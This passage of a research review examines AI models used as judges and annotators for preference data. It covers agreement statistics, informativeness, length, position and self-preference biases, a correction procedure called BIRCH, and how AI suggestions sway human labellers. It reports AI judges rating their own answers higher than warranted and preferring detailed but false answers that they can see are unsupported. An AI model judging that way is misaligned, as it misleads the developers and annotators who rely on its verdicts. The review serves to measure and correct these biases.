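kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if they kept their label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. If both call half the suggestions useful, expected agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 74% raw agreement.

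GPT-5.4 first reached a kappa of 0.40 against the students' majority vote. It approved too many suggestions, including 43% of those that people had rejected. Kappa rose to 0.48 after the researchers added an instruction to be very harsh and to reject any suggestion that three people would not all accept. With 43 items, that rise amounts to about two changed verdicts, and the researchers do not report testing the new wording on fresh suggestions. GPT-5.5 later reached 0.59.

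The researchers compare these values with the kappa of 0.724 between the human experts, which they treat as a ceiling. By their calculation, GPT-5.4 reached 67% of it and GPT-5.5 reached 82%. But the 0.724 appears to come from after the students had debated their disagreements and changed nine labels. Before the debate, their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters, was only 0.38, which is lower than both models' values.

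The right ceiling depends on whom the model would replace. A model that replaces one annotator working alone should be compared with the lower figure, and one that replaces a panel with the higher figure. The higher figure should be treated with some caution, because people who debate a label may agree afterwards because one of them was persuasive.

Kappa also doesn't show how lenient a judge is. GPT-5.4 labeled 45% of the main system's suggestions as useful, while GPT-5.5 labeled 64% as useful, yet both ranked the study's three systems in the same order. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank systems even when its individual labels depend heavily on the model version.

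### When models agree with one another

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that models agreed with each other more often than people did. They built a Chinese-language text dataset with AI labels, then had three PhD students and six models judge 300 of its preference pairs. Any two students agreed on 77 to 80% of the pairs, a student and a model on 74 to 90%, and two models on 90 to 96%.

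Some of this difference comes from the procedure. Students gave one verdict per pair, while each model scored both answers on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored them again in reverse order. The averaged scores decided the model's label. Averaging reduces random variation, so it would make the models' labels steadier even if their judgement were no better than the students'. Students could also declare a tie, whereas two averaged scores are presumably rarely equal.

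Shared mistakes could account for the rest, and a rough calculation suggests how large their part is. Treat each pair as a choice between two answers, and assume that raters make their mistakes independently:

- The students agreed with one another 78.4% of the time on average, which implies that each chose the more popular answer on 87.7% of pairs.
- Students and models agreed 82.9% of the time on average, which implies 93.6% for each model.
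- Two independent raters who choose the more popular answer 93.6% of the time would agree on 88.0% of pairs.

The models agreed on 92.7% of pairs. Under these assumptions, both models chose the less popular answer on about 2.7% of pairs, compared with 0.4% if their mistakes had been independent. Some pairs may be hard for everyone, so the extra overlap doesn't necessarily reflect a shared bias. Still, a second model's agreement adds less support for a label than an independent rater's would.

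Jin and colleagues call the AI labels reliable mainly because the models agree with people. That is better evidence than the models' agreement with each other, because models can agree perfectly and all be wrong. They can easily pick up the same habits, since developers train them on overlapping text and sometimes on the output of other models.

Their mistakes don't overlap completely, however. When Lian and colleagues combined several of the best models' votes on the emotion clips, the result generally matched people better than a single model did, which would not happen if all the models failed on the same clips. Adding too many weaker models lowered agreement again.

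### What goes with high agreement

The table lists the results reported as raw agreement or accuracy on pairs. A dash means the main results include no matching figure for people.

| Study | Items | Model with people | People with one another | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (2024) | 400 text pairs | GPT-4: 59.7% | 56.1% | Counted |
| Jin and colleagues (2025) | 300 Chinese text pairs | Six models: 82.9% on average | 78.4% | Allowed |
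| Chen and colleagues (2024) | About 8,000 pairs about images | GPT-4V: 63.6% | — | Counted |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Single turns with text and images | Five models: 50–54% | — | Not specified |
| Lian and colleagues (2025) | Video clips with unanimous labels | Best of 20 models: 67.3% | 69.3%, before the filter | Excluded |

These percentages are not a fair way to rank the studies, because the number of permitted labels differs. If all permitted labels are equally common, guessing gives 33% agreement with three options and 50% with two. After correction for chance, GPT-4's 59.7% on text, with three options, is about 0.40, while Qwen2.5-Omni's 67.3% on emotion, with two, is only about 0.35.

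Even after correcting for chance, the figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4's measures agreement with individual students, Qwen2.5-Omni's with a unanimous panel on clips that passed a filter, and GPT-4V's with the researchers' own labels. Even the two text studies differ in language, in the models that wrote the answers and in how the judges reached a verdict.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, and several suggest that agreement depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people more often as the chatbots became less evenly matched. Large differences in quality may also help explain the high figures in *TaP*, whose answers came from 65 models, the largest more than 400 times the size of the smallest.

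Agreement also varies widely by task. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4V matched the human choice on 92% of pairs about AI-generated images but only 65% of pairs about science questions, excluding ties. Including ties lowered its agreement on maths questions from 80% to 56%. GPT-4V was much less reliable at recognising that two answers were equally good than at picking the better one.

The effect of the medium is harder to isolate. In Align Anything's check, people agreed with one another less on images, video and audio than on text, so lower agreement between a model and people in those media may partly reflect disagreement among the people themselves. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model and the same people on comparable tasks in each medium, and reporting exact figures for how often the model agrees with people and how often people agree with one another.

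Clear instructions probably help, but the evidence is thinner. In the website study, more than half of the experts' disagreements were over medium-priority suggestions, because they found it hard to decide whether these were useful enough. A definition of "useful enough", with examples on either side of the line, might have helped both the experts and the model. More elaborate instructions can also reduce agreement. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V work through three extra reasoning steps before judging images, it invented fewer details, but its agreement with people on pairs fell from 68% to 56%, counting ties. They suggest that a mistake in an early step can lead to a wrong final judgment.

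## Controlled tests of what AI judges respond to

An agreement rate doesn't show what an AI judge bases its verdicts on. A controlled test changes one thing in the judge's input and checks whether the verdict changes. In the market-stall example, a researcher could black out the photograph, swap the order of the answers, pad "Oranges." with empty words, or tell the judge that it wrote answer B itself. Blacking out the photograph should change some verdicts, because the judge can't check for lemons without it. The other changes should make no difference, so if they do, the judge is biased.

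Many of these tests need no human labels, since researchers only compare the judge's verdicts before and after the change. Some studies instead sort existing pairs into groups and compare the judge's accuracy across them. Sorting takes less work, but the groups may also differ in ways the study isn't testing.

### Judging pictures without the picture

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had AI judges compare answers to questions about images, first with the image and then without it. They used the pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and a harder set, VL-RewardBench, whose 1,247 pairs all come from questions that several small models had gotten wrong.

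GPT-4o matched the human labels on 66.45% of pairs in the first benchmark when given the image and 65.46% when not. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.12% and 57.92%. Results were similar for five other judges. The image never raised agreement by more than about four points, and two judges did slightly better without it on the first benchmark.

This could be harmless, as with GPT-4V's verdicts without the image, if the text alone is enough to identify the weaker answer in most pairs. The important cases are those where the text points to the wrong answer.

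### Informativeness bias

To find such cases, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one that added more explanations, facts, context or examples beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o was given only the text and told to ignore correctness. People who judged 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with its choices 91% of the time on one and 94% on the other.

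The researchers then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the richer answer, and defined *informativeness bias* as a difference in accuracy:

informativeness bias = accuracy when the richer answer is right − accuracy when the richer answer is wrong

An answer counts as right if people preferred it. Five judges had these results on the first benchmark, in percent and percentage points. The last column averages the two accuracies, giving the score a judge would get if the two kinds of pair were equally common.

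| Judge | Richer answer right | Richer answer wrong | Informativeness bias | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 53.9 |

Because the researchers sorted these pairs instead of altering them, the pairs in which the richer answer was wrong might be harder. But difficulty can't explain the whole gap. A judge that guessed would be right half the time, while GPT-4o was right on about a quarter of those pairs, so something was drawing it towards the wrong answer.

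A judge with low bias can still be inaccurate. Phi-4-multimodal has the smallest bias in the table but also the lowest balanced accuracy, because it is less reliable when the richer answer is right.

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates two ways an AI judge can fail. The judge may misread the image, which requires better vision to fix, or it may read the image correctly when questioned and still accept a plausible false claim when judging, which a better judging procedure could fix. In one example of the second failure, the judge compares two answers to a question about a park's name. One answer explains that the picture doesn't show the name, and the other gives a name and claims that it is carved on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, yet when Zou and colleagues ask the same model directly, it correctly replies that the name isn't visible.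 They show several cases like this but don't report how common they are.

### How a benchmark can hide the bias

In the first benchmark, the richer answer is wrong in only 32% of pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy is therefore mostly its accuracy on the other 68%:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4

When Zou and colleagues removed pairs until the richer answer was wrong in half of them, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, not far above guessing. If the richer answer were wrong in 60% of pairs, GPT-4o would be right about half the time. A developer who collects pairs to discourage hallucination could easily end up with a dataset like that.

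A rule that always chose the richer answer, without using the image, would match about 68% of the human labels. The best of the eight judges in the study's main results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 67.6%. From these totals alone, readers could not distinguish a judge that examines the image from one that rewards detail.

### Is it only a preference for length?

Richer answers tend to be longer, and researchers already knew that AI judges favour long answers. Zou and colleagues measured this *length bias* the same way, by subtracting a judge's accuracy when the shorter answer is right from its accuracy when the longer one is right. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 9.9, each well below that model's informativeness bias.

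The usual way to control for length is to make the two answers equally long or to tell the judge to ignore length. The researchers matched the lengths by having GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordiness, without adding information, and kept the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so length seems to account for about a quarter of it. The true share may be larger, because padding makes an answer worse to read, and a judge that marks down repetition would have a legitimate reason to favour the more informative answer.

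Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, isolated the effect of length more directly by giving five multimodal judges an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning. Some judges strongly favoured the wordier version. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork, and warns that accuracy against human labels can hide such differences.

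### BIRCH, which corrects the answers before comparing them

Making the answers equally long leaves most of the informativeness bias in place, so Zou and colleagues designed a judging procedure called BIRCH to make the judge use the image. The judge first checks each answer against the image, corrects errors and removes unsupported claims, explaining why. If an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show which model it is, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it can't confirm the model. It then merges the two corrected answers into one reference text, compares the original answers with that text and picks the better one.

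In the market-stall example, the reference would mention the oranges, the cart, the awning and the customer, but not the lemons. A judge comparing answer B with the reference would find that most of B's details are correct but that the lemons are made up.

The researchers also tried having the judge write its own answer first and use that as the reference. This made the judge too strict, because it rejected true details that its own answer didn't mention. GPT-4o became more accurate when the richer answer was wrong but less accurate when the richer answer was right, and its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. BIRCH avoids this problem by building the reference from details in the candidate answers.

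With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on the first benchmark and from 61.1% to 67.0% on the second. Across eight judges and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from about 2.6 to 9.8 points and were generally larger for judges with better vision. For the one judge the researchers timed, the procedure increased the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

Much of the bias remains with BIRCH. When the richer answer is wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rises from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected by chance, and its informativeness bias is 44.8 points. Sometimes the judge copies a mistake into the reference. In one case it missed that an answer gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million. In another, the reference was sound, but the judge still chose the richer, worse answer. BIRCH makes an AI annotator more accurate, but people still need to check pairs in which one answer makes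 many more claims about the image than the other.

### Human labels and newer judges

Zou and colleagues treat human annotators as unbiased, so people have an informativeness bias of zero by definition. But detail can mislead people too. A labeller who doesn't check for lemons picks answer B, and an AI judge that makes the same mistake gets credit for agreeing. Errors that people and judges share make the judges look less biased than they are.

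The researchers found many human errors and corrected them before running their tests. In one, the recorded preference was for an answer that counted 27 flags in a picture with clearly many more, over an answer that said there were too many to count. The corrections probably made the labels more accurate, but the final labels now depend partly on the judgement of people who had a hypothesis to test.

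The judges in the study are no longer new. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of them on the first benchmark, the researchers report overall accuracy but don't break it down by richer and poorer answers. Lee and colleagues tested 26 somewhat newer models on a related weakness. Each judge scored a single answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers blacked out the image, deleted the question, did both, or replaced the image with an unrelated one. They measured the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. A drop from 9 to 3, for example, counts as 0.75, because the score could have fallen by at most 8.

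| Judge | Black image | Black image, no question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Gemini 3 Pro almost always lowered an answer's score when the evidence for it was removed. GPT-5.1 lowered its scores only a little, even when it had neither the question nor the image. Both are advanced models, so general ability is a poor guide to whether a judge checks the image. Lee and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the gap.

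A judge may not be able to sensibly score an answer about a black rectangle, so the researchers repeated the test on three judges with an option to decline. GPT-5 mini declined 17% of the time, and the overall pattern persisted in the remaining cases. Telling the judges to inspect each part of the input in turn slightly raised average scores across all the tests, from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model.

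These results don't measure Gemini 3 Pro's informativeness bias, because a judge that detects a missing picture might still prefer a detailed but false answer when the picture is present. Neither study tested GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which the website study used as judges. Anyone who wants to use such a model as an annotator would have to run the test on it, which requires only a few hundred pairs with carefully checked labels.

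### Position bias

An AI judge may also favour an answer because it comes first or second. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 text models compare answers of about equal quality in both orders. Their figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its verdict after the swap on about 84% of pairs, Grok-4-Fast on about 67%, and Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, on about 1%. A judge guessing at random would keep its verdict on 50%, so Llama-3.2-3B was choosing almost entirely by position. This bias should matter less when one answer is clearly better.

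The usual correction for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. A team can then discard the pairs with contradictory verdicts, as in the swap check for *SPA-VL*, or average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. Averaging keeps the close calls and records them as near ties. Neither method changes a preference that is the same in both orders.

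### When a judge prefers its own answer

*Self-preference* is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It matters for annotation because the same model often writes some of the answers and then judges them, as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro may have done in Align Anything. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that usually picks its own answer may be correctly choosing the better one. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to tests that only count how often a model judges its own text superior. The same objection applies to a short test by Lee and colleagues, in which multimodal judges tended to give their own answers higher scores.

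The Bradley-Terry formula shows why a count isn't enough. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the judge's choice as

P(judge picks its own answer) = sigmoid(quality gap + bias)

If the judge picks its own answer 73% of the time, the sum in the brackets is about 1. This could mean that the answer is better by 1 and the judge has no bias, or that the answer is no better and the bias is 1. To separate quality from bias, the researchers (a different group from the one behind *MLLM-as-a-Judge*) estimated quality with a majority vote of three other models. They then subtracted the win rate these models gave the judge's answers from the win rate the judge gave its own answers.

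Subtracting the outside models' win rate from the one a model gives itself can reverse a finding of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers 52.3% of wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the three outside models gave them 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so the two models' judgments alone would suggest a slight self-preference in one or both. The outside models are an imperfect reference, since they agreed with people on 74 of 100 sampled pairs. With 500 questions per test, gaps of two or three points could also be chance.

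By this measure, small models seemed much more biased than large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct over-rated itself by 41.7 points and the 14B version by only 2.1. But random judging could also explain the small model's result. If a model's answers deserve to win 10% of contests and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time. It will then appear to over-rate itself by 40 points, even though it has no preference for its own answers.

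Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, so that a vote for it was a mistake. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and had the judge vote again:

self-preference = P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

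A judge that is merely poor at the task will make both mistakes equally often. Applied to the data from *Beyond the Surface* on general instructions, the control gave these results for the Qwen2.5 models, in percent and percentage points:

| Judge's size | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for others' losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
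| 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest model's judgments were close to chance, and its self-preference disappeared. The larger models were better judges overall but had a clearer self-preference. The 32B model voted for its own losing answers about twice as often as for other models' losing answers. The earlier score could hide this because it covers all the questions, including those on which the judge's own answer was better. If the judge fails to recognise some of its deserved wins, those errors partly offset the votes it wrongly gives itself on other questions.

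Across four earlier experimental designs and 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging. With their control applied, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The judges differed widely, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B disfavoured its own by 12.6 points. The control is also weaker on open-ended questions, where other AI models decided which answers had lost. Another model's answer may also be more obviously worse than the judge's own, which would make the judge look self-preferring.

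### Judges that under-rate themselves

Yang and colleagues separated quality from bias in a third way, by comparing only answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers by 20 other models, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders in which the pair could be shown. From this they subtracted how often the judge picked an arbitrarily chosen answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

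Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

These figures may reflect taste as much as self-preference. The baseline can't remove a judge's general liking for a style, though the researchers argue that it does. When neither answer is the judge's own, they are equally likely to count either one, so the baseline is half the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped, whatever the judge likes. If LongCat writes long answers and prefers long answers from any source, it will appear to favour itself. Claude may similarly mark down something about its own style that GPT-5 and Gemini don't. The resulting labels are skewed either way, but a developer would need a different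 remedy in each case, because a judge with a general taste for length would also mislabel pairs that contain none of its own answers.

Researchers using other methods have also found judges that under-rate their own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's rating of its own answers with the average rating from other judges. On one set of questions, GLM-4-flash over-rated itself by 90% and GPT-4o under-rated itself by 38%. In the tests by Roytburg and colleagues, GPT-4 chose its own losing news summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' losing summaries, though these results come from only 59 and 104 examples. A team therefore can't assume that an AI annotator will favour its own answers, or correct for self-preference by deducting a fixed amount.

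### How well the corrections work

Evidence is mixed on whether having the judge reason step by step before it votes helps. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that it sometimes made the problem slightly worse.

Separate verdicts worked better. The judge chose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This reduced self-preference in all four strongly biased models tested, by 31.5% on average. LongCat's 69.9% reduction accounts for much of that average, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%.

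Rewriting both answers in the same style removes some of the cues that might lead a judge to favour its own text. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite all answers in an "attractive" style, the amount by which Llama-3.1-8B over-rated itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The drawback for preference data is that style is part of what people like or dislike in an answer.

Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the ratings afterwards. A small neural network reweights each verdict according to how closely the answer resembles the one the judge would have written. It is trained to pull every judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. On 100 new questions, the judges' errors in rating themselves ranged from −15% to +4% after the adjustment, compared with −21% to +56% before it. This was expected, since the training rewards agreement among judges. The rise in average correlation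 with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence that the adjustment helps.

The researchers acknowledge that a consensus can't correct a bias that most judges share. Informativeness bias is probably one, since every judge in Zou and colleagues' table had it. Averaging those judges would cancel some of their individual biases but would not remove the shared preference for detailed but false answers.

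The simplest precaution is not to let a model judge its own answers. If that isn't possible, a team should at least hide which model wrote each answer, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's biases the verdict in both directions. Excluding the judge's own answers may not be enough, however. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which tests judges only on other models' answers, cites earlier studies in which judges favoured models from their own family even after adjustment for quality. For a dataset with answers from GPT-4o, a judge from a different developer would therefore be safer, if the team has also tested that judge for the other biases.

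## How seeing the model's label changes the human label

Many joint annotation projects count on people to catch an AI annotator's mistakes, such as a preference for detailed but false answers. But people who see the model's label before they decide may go along with it. This anchoring changes the labels that later train a model. It also raises the reported agreement between people and the model, which makes the labels look more trustworthy even though people chose them less independently.

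Suppose that annotators working alone would agree with a model on 65% of items. They now see its labels first and adopt them outright half the time. Agreement is 100% on that half and still 65% on the rest:

measured agreement = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 65% = 82.5%

This is arithmetic, not an estimate for any dataset, even though PKU-SafeRLHF's crowdworkers, who saw GPT-4's suggested labels, happened to agree with it at almost the same rate. People who copied nothing and really did agree with the model that often would produce the same 82.5%. To tell the two apart, a team has to know the unaided rate:

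share adopted = (measured agreement − unaided agreement) / (1 − unaided agreement)

### Subjective labels move towards the model

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 paid participants through Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main test, annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in 200 quotes about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without GPT-4's labels, while the others saw them as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

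The annotators' majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, and 81 to 87%, depending on the format, when they saw them. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

A majority vote among five annotators magnifies the change in each person's behaviour, because the suggestions pull all five in the same direction and voting can't cancel that out. Suppose all the labels were equally obvious, and each annotator chose GPT-4's label 45% of the time alone and 70% of the time with suggestions. The majority would then choose GPT-4's label about 41% of the time without suggestions and 84% with them, even though each annotator would adopt only a little under half of the suggestions they would otherwise have passed over.

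The suggestions also changed the impression the labels gave of the speakers. By majority vote, annotators without suggestions found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while those who saw plain-text suggestions found it in 19. GPT-4's average F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing labels and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against the aided ones. The average F1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen Llama's suggestions.

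The themes have no verified answers, so whether the aided labels were worse can't be judged. GPT-4 may have found some themes that people missed. But its labels agreed with Llama's (0.62) more than either model's labels agreed with those of unaided people, so the two models may label themes in a similar way that differs from how people do.

Annotators who saw suggestions spent 66 to 91 seconds on a quote, compared with 54 seconds for those working alone, partly because the aided groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The aided annotators felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group.

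Suggestions can save time when labelling takes a lot of manual work. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 annotators divided videos into segments. For most of them, starting from a model's segments cut the time by a median of 35% and made their results more alike. The researchers attributed the greater similarity to clearer boundaries, not to a change in meaning. A preference label takes only a click, so a suggested preference can save much time only if the annotator reads or watches less before deciding.

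### Factual tasks, where suggestions can help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI suggestions on a task with right answers. Workers recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Ten groups of raters saw different parts of this output or none of it.

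The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were more accurate than unaided raters when the assistant's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Also showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85% when the assistant was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. These two effects offset each other, so the fuller output brought no significant gain overall. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

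The benefit of evidence disappeared with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and output that included verdicts and confidence levels now lowered accuracy. A team that tests its interface on new annotators could therefore choose a form of help that makes the same people less accurate a few months later.

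Whether people correct an AI's label also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted errors in them. Annotators caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. Modern AI judges seldom garble numbers and more often make misjudgements, which are closer to the errors people missed. However, everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than anchoring.

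Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half the annotators to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement, 66% without). Preference projects create a similar incentive to accept the model's label if they ask for a written reason only when an annotator rejects it. Asking for a reason whether the annotator accepts or rejects the label would remove that incentive.

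Annotators with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did showing annotators three wrong AI suggestions at the start.

### Preference pairs remain untested

None of these experiments used preference pairs. There appears to be no published trial in which some annotators saw a model's suggested choice while choosing between two answers and others did not.

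For matters of taste, the theme-labelling experiment is probably the better guide. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of behavioural research to argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context, and a suggested label could easily be such a cue. Judging a pair in which one answer contains a checkable error, such as the lemons in the market-stall example, is more like fact-checking, so evidence might help there.

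*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment at the 2024 round of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search technology, in which people edited a model's suggested labels for whether a document was relevant to a search query. The organisers found no obvious benefit over leaving the labelling entirely to the model.

### Human labels that come from chatbots

Annotators can also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a summarising task. From keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They doubted that the figure would hold for other tasks, because chatbots are well suited to summarising.

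Later estimates vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use in the written answers, especially copying and pasting. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using one, but could not confirm which answers came from a chatbot.

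Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined chat histories and work records from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these workers, 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The true share could be higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower across the whole platform, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

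About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which is the format of a preference label. Prolific's optional detector checks only free text. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions were known to forbid AI.

A rate of 1% might do little harm in a survey with a thousand respondents. Preference datasets are more vulnerable because a few people often do much of the labelling, and chatbot use is also concentrated, with 5% of the workers accounting for 64% of the assisted submissions. PKU-SafeRLHF had 28 annotators. If a team of that size split the work equally, one person who always asked a chatbot would supply 3.6% of the labels.

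None of these studies gives a separate figure for people paid to compare AI answers, so the number of preference labels sold as human but made with a model's help is unknown. Some developers openly let annotators consult models, as Skywork's did.

### Designs that limit anchoring

A project can have people label first and show them the model's label afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, does this to keep the first judgement independent. The model's labels still helped catch omissions, such as when annotators had not applied the label "vegetarian" to a speaker who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

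Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested this design with 51 high-school students, who looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a small image classifier, in random order and four weeks apart. In the session with the classifier, they gave a diagnosis, saw the classifier's, and then kept or changed their own. Their first diagnoses in that session were as accurate as those they made alone (60.4% in both), so working alongside a classifier doesn't seem to have affected their initial judgement.

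The students changed 243 of about 2,550 diagnoses after seeing the classifier's. Even if every change was towards the classifier's diagnosis, they adopted it in only about 22% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. That is well below the rough estimate of just under half for the theme labels, where people saw the suggestion first. The order may not explain the difference, because the tasks and the people also differed, and no group of students saw the classifier's diagnosis before giving their own.

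The classifier's apparent benefit depended on which labels were treated as correct. Seeing its diagnosis raised accuracy by 4.9 points when measured against the labels in the public archive that supplied the X-rays, but the classifier had learned from the same archive's labels. A radiologist and two trainees regraded the 50 images and judged 23 too ambiguous to call. Those 23 had accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gain. On the other 27, scored by the new grades, the gain was 1.5 points. The three graders often disagreed with one another, so their grades aren't definitive either. A preference project would face the same problem if it checked its annotators against labels that the AI annotator, or a closely related model, had helped to produce.

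Having annotators label each item before they see the model's label doesn't prevent inflated agreement if the project keeps only the final label. Zheng and colleagues' raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. If annotators first agreed with a model on 65% of items and then switched to its label on 34% of the rest, agreement would rise to about 77%. To avoid this, the project would have to store the first labels and calculate agreement from those.

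Another design shows annotators the reasons for a verdict but not the verdict. Jain and colleagues' results support this design when the reasons are quoted evidence. Adding the assistant's own reasoning to that evidence, still without a verdict, produced no significant gain overall. For a pair of answers about a picture, a tool could list the objects each answer mentions and mark where they appear, without naming a winner. That would point an annotator to the missing lemons, but nobody has shown that such a tool improves preference labels.

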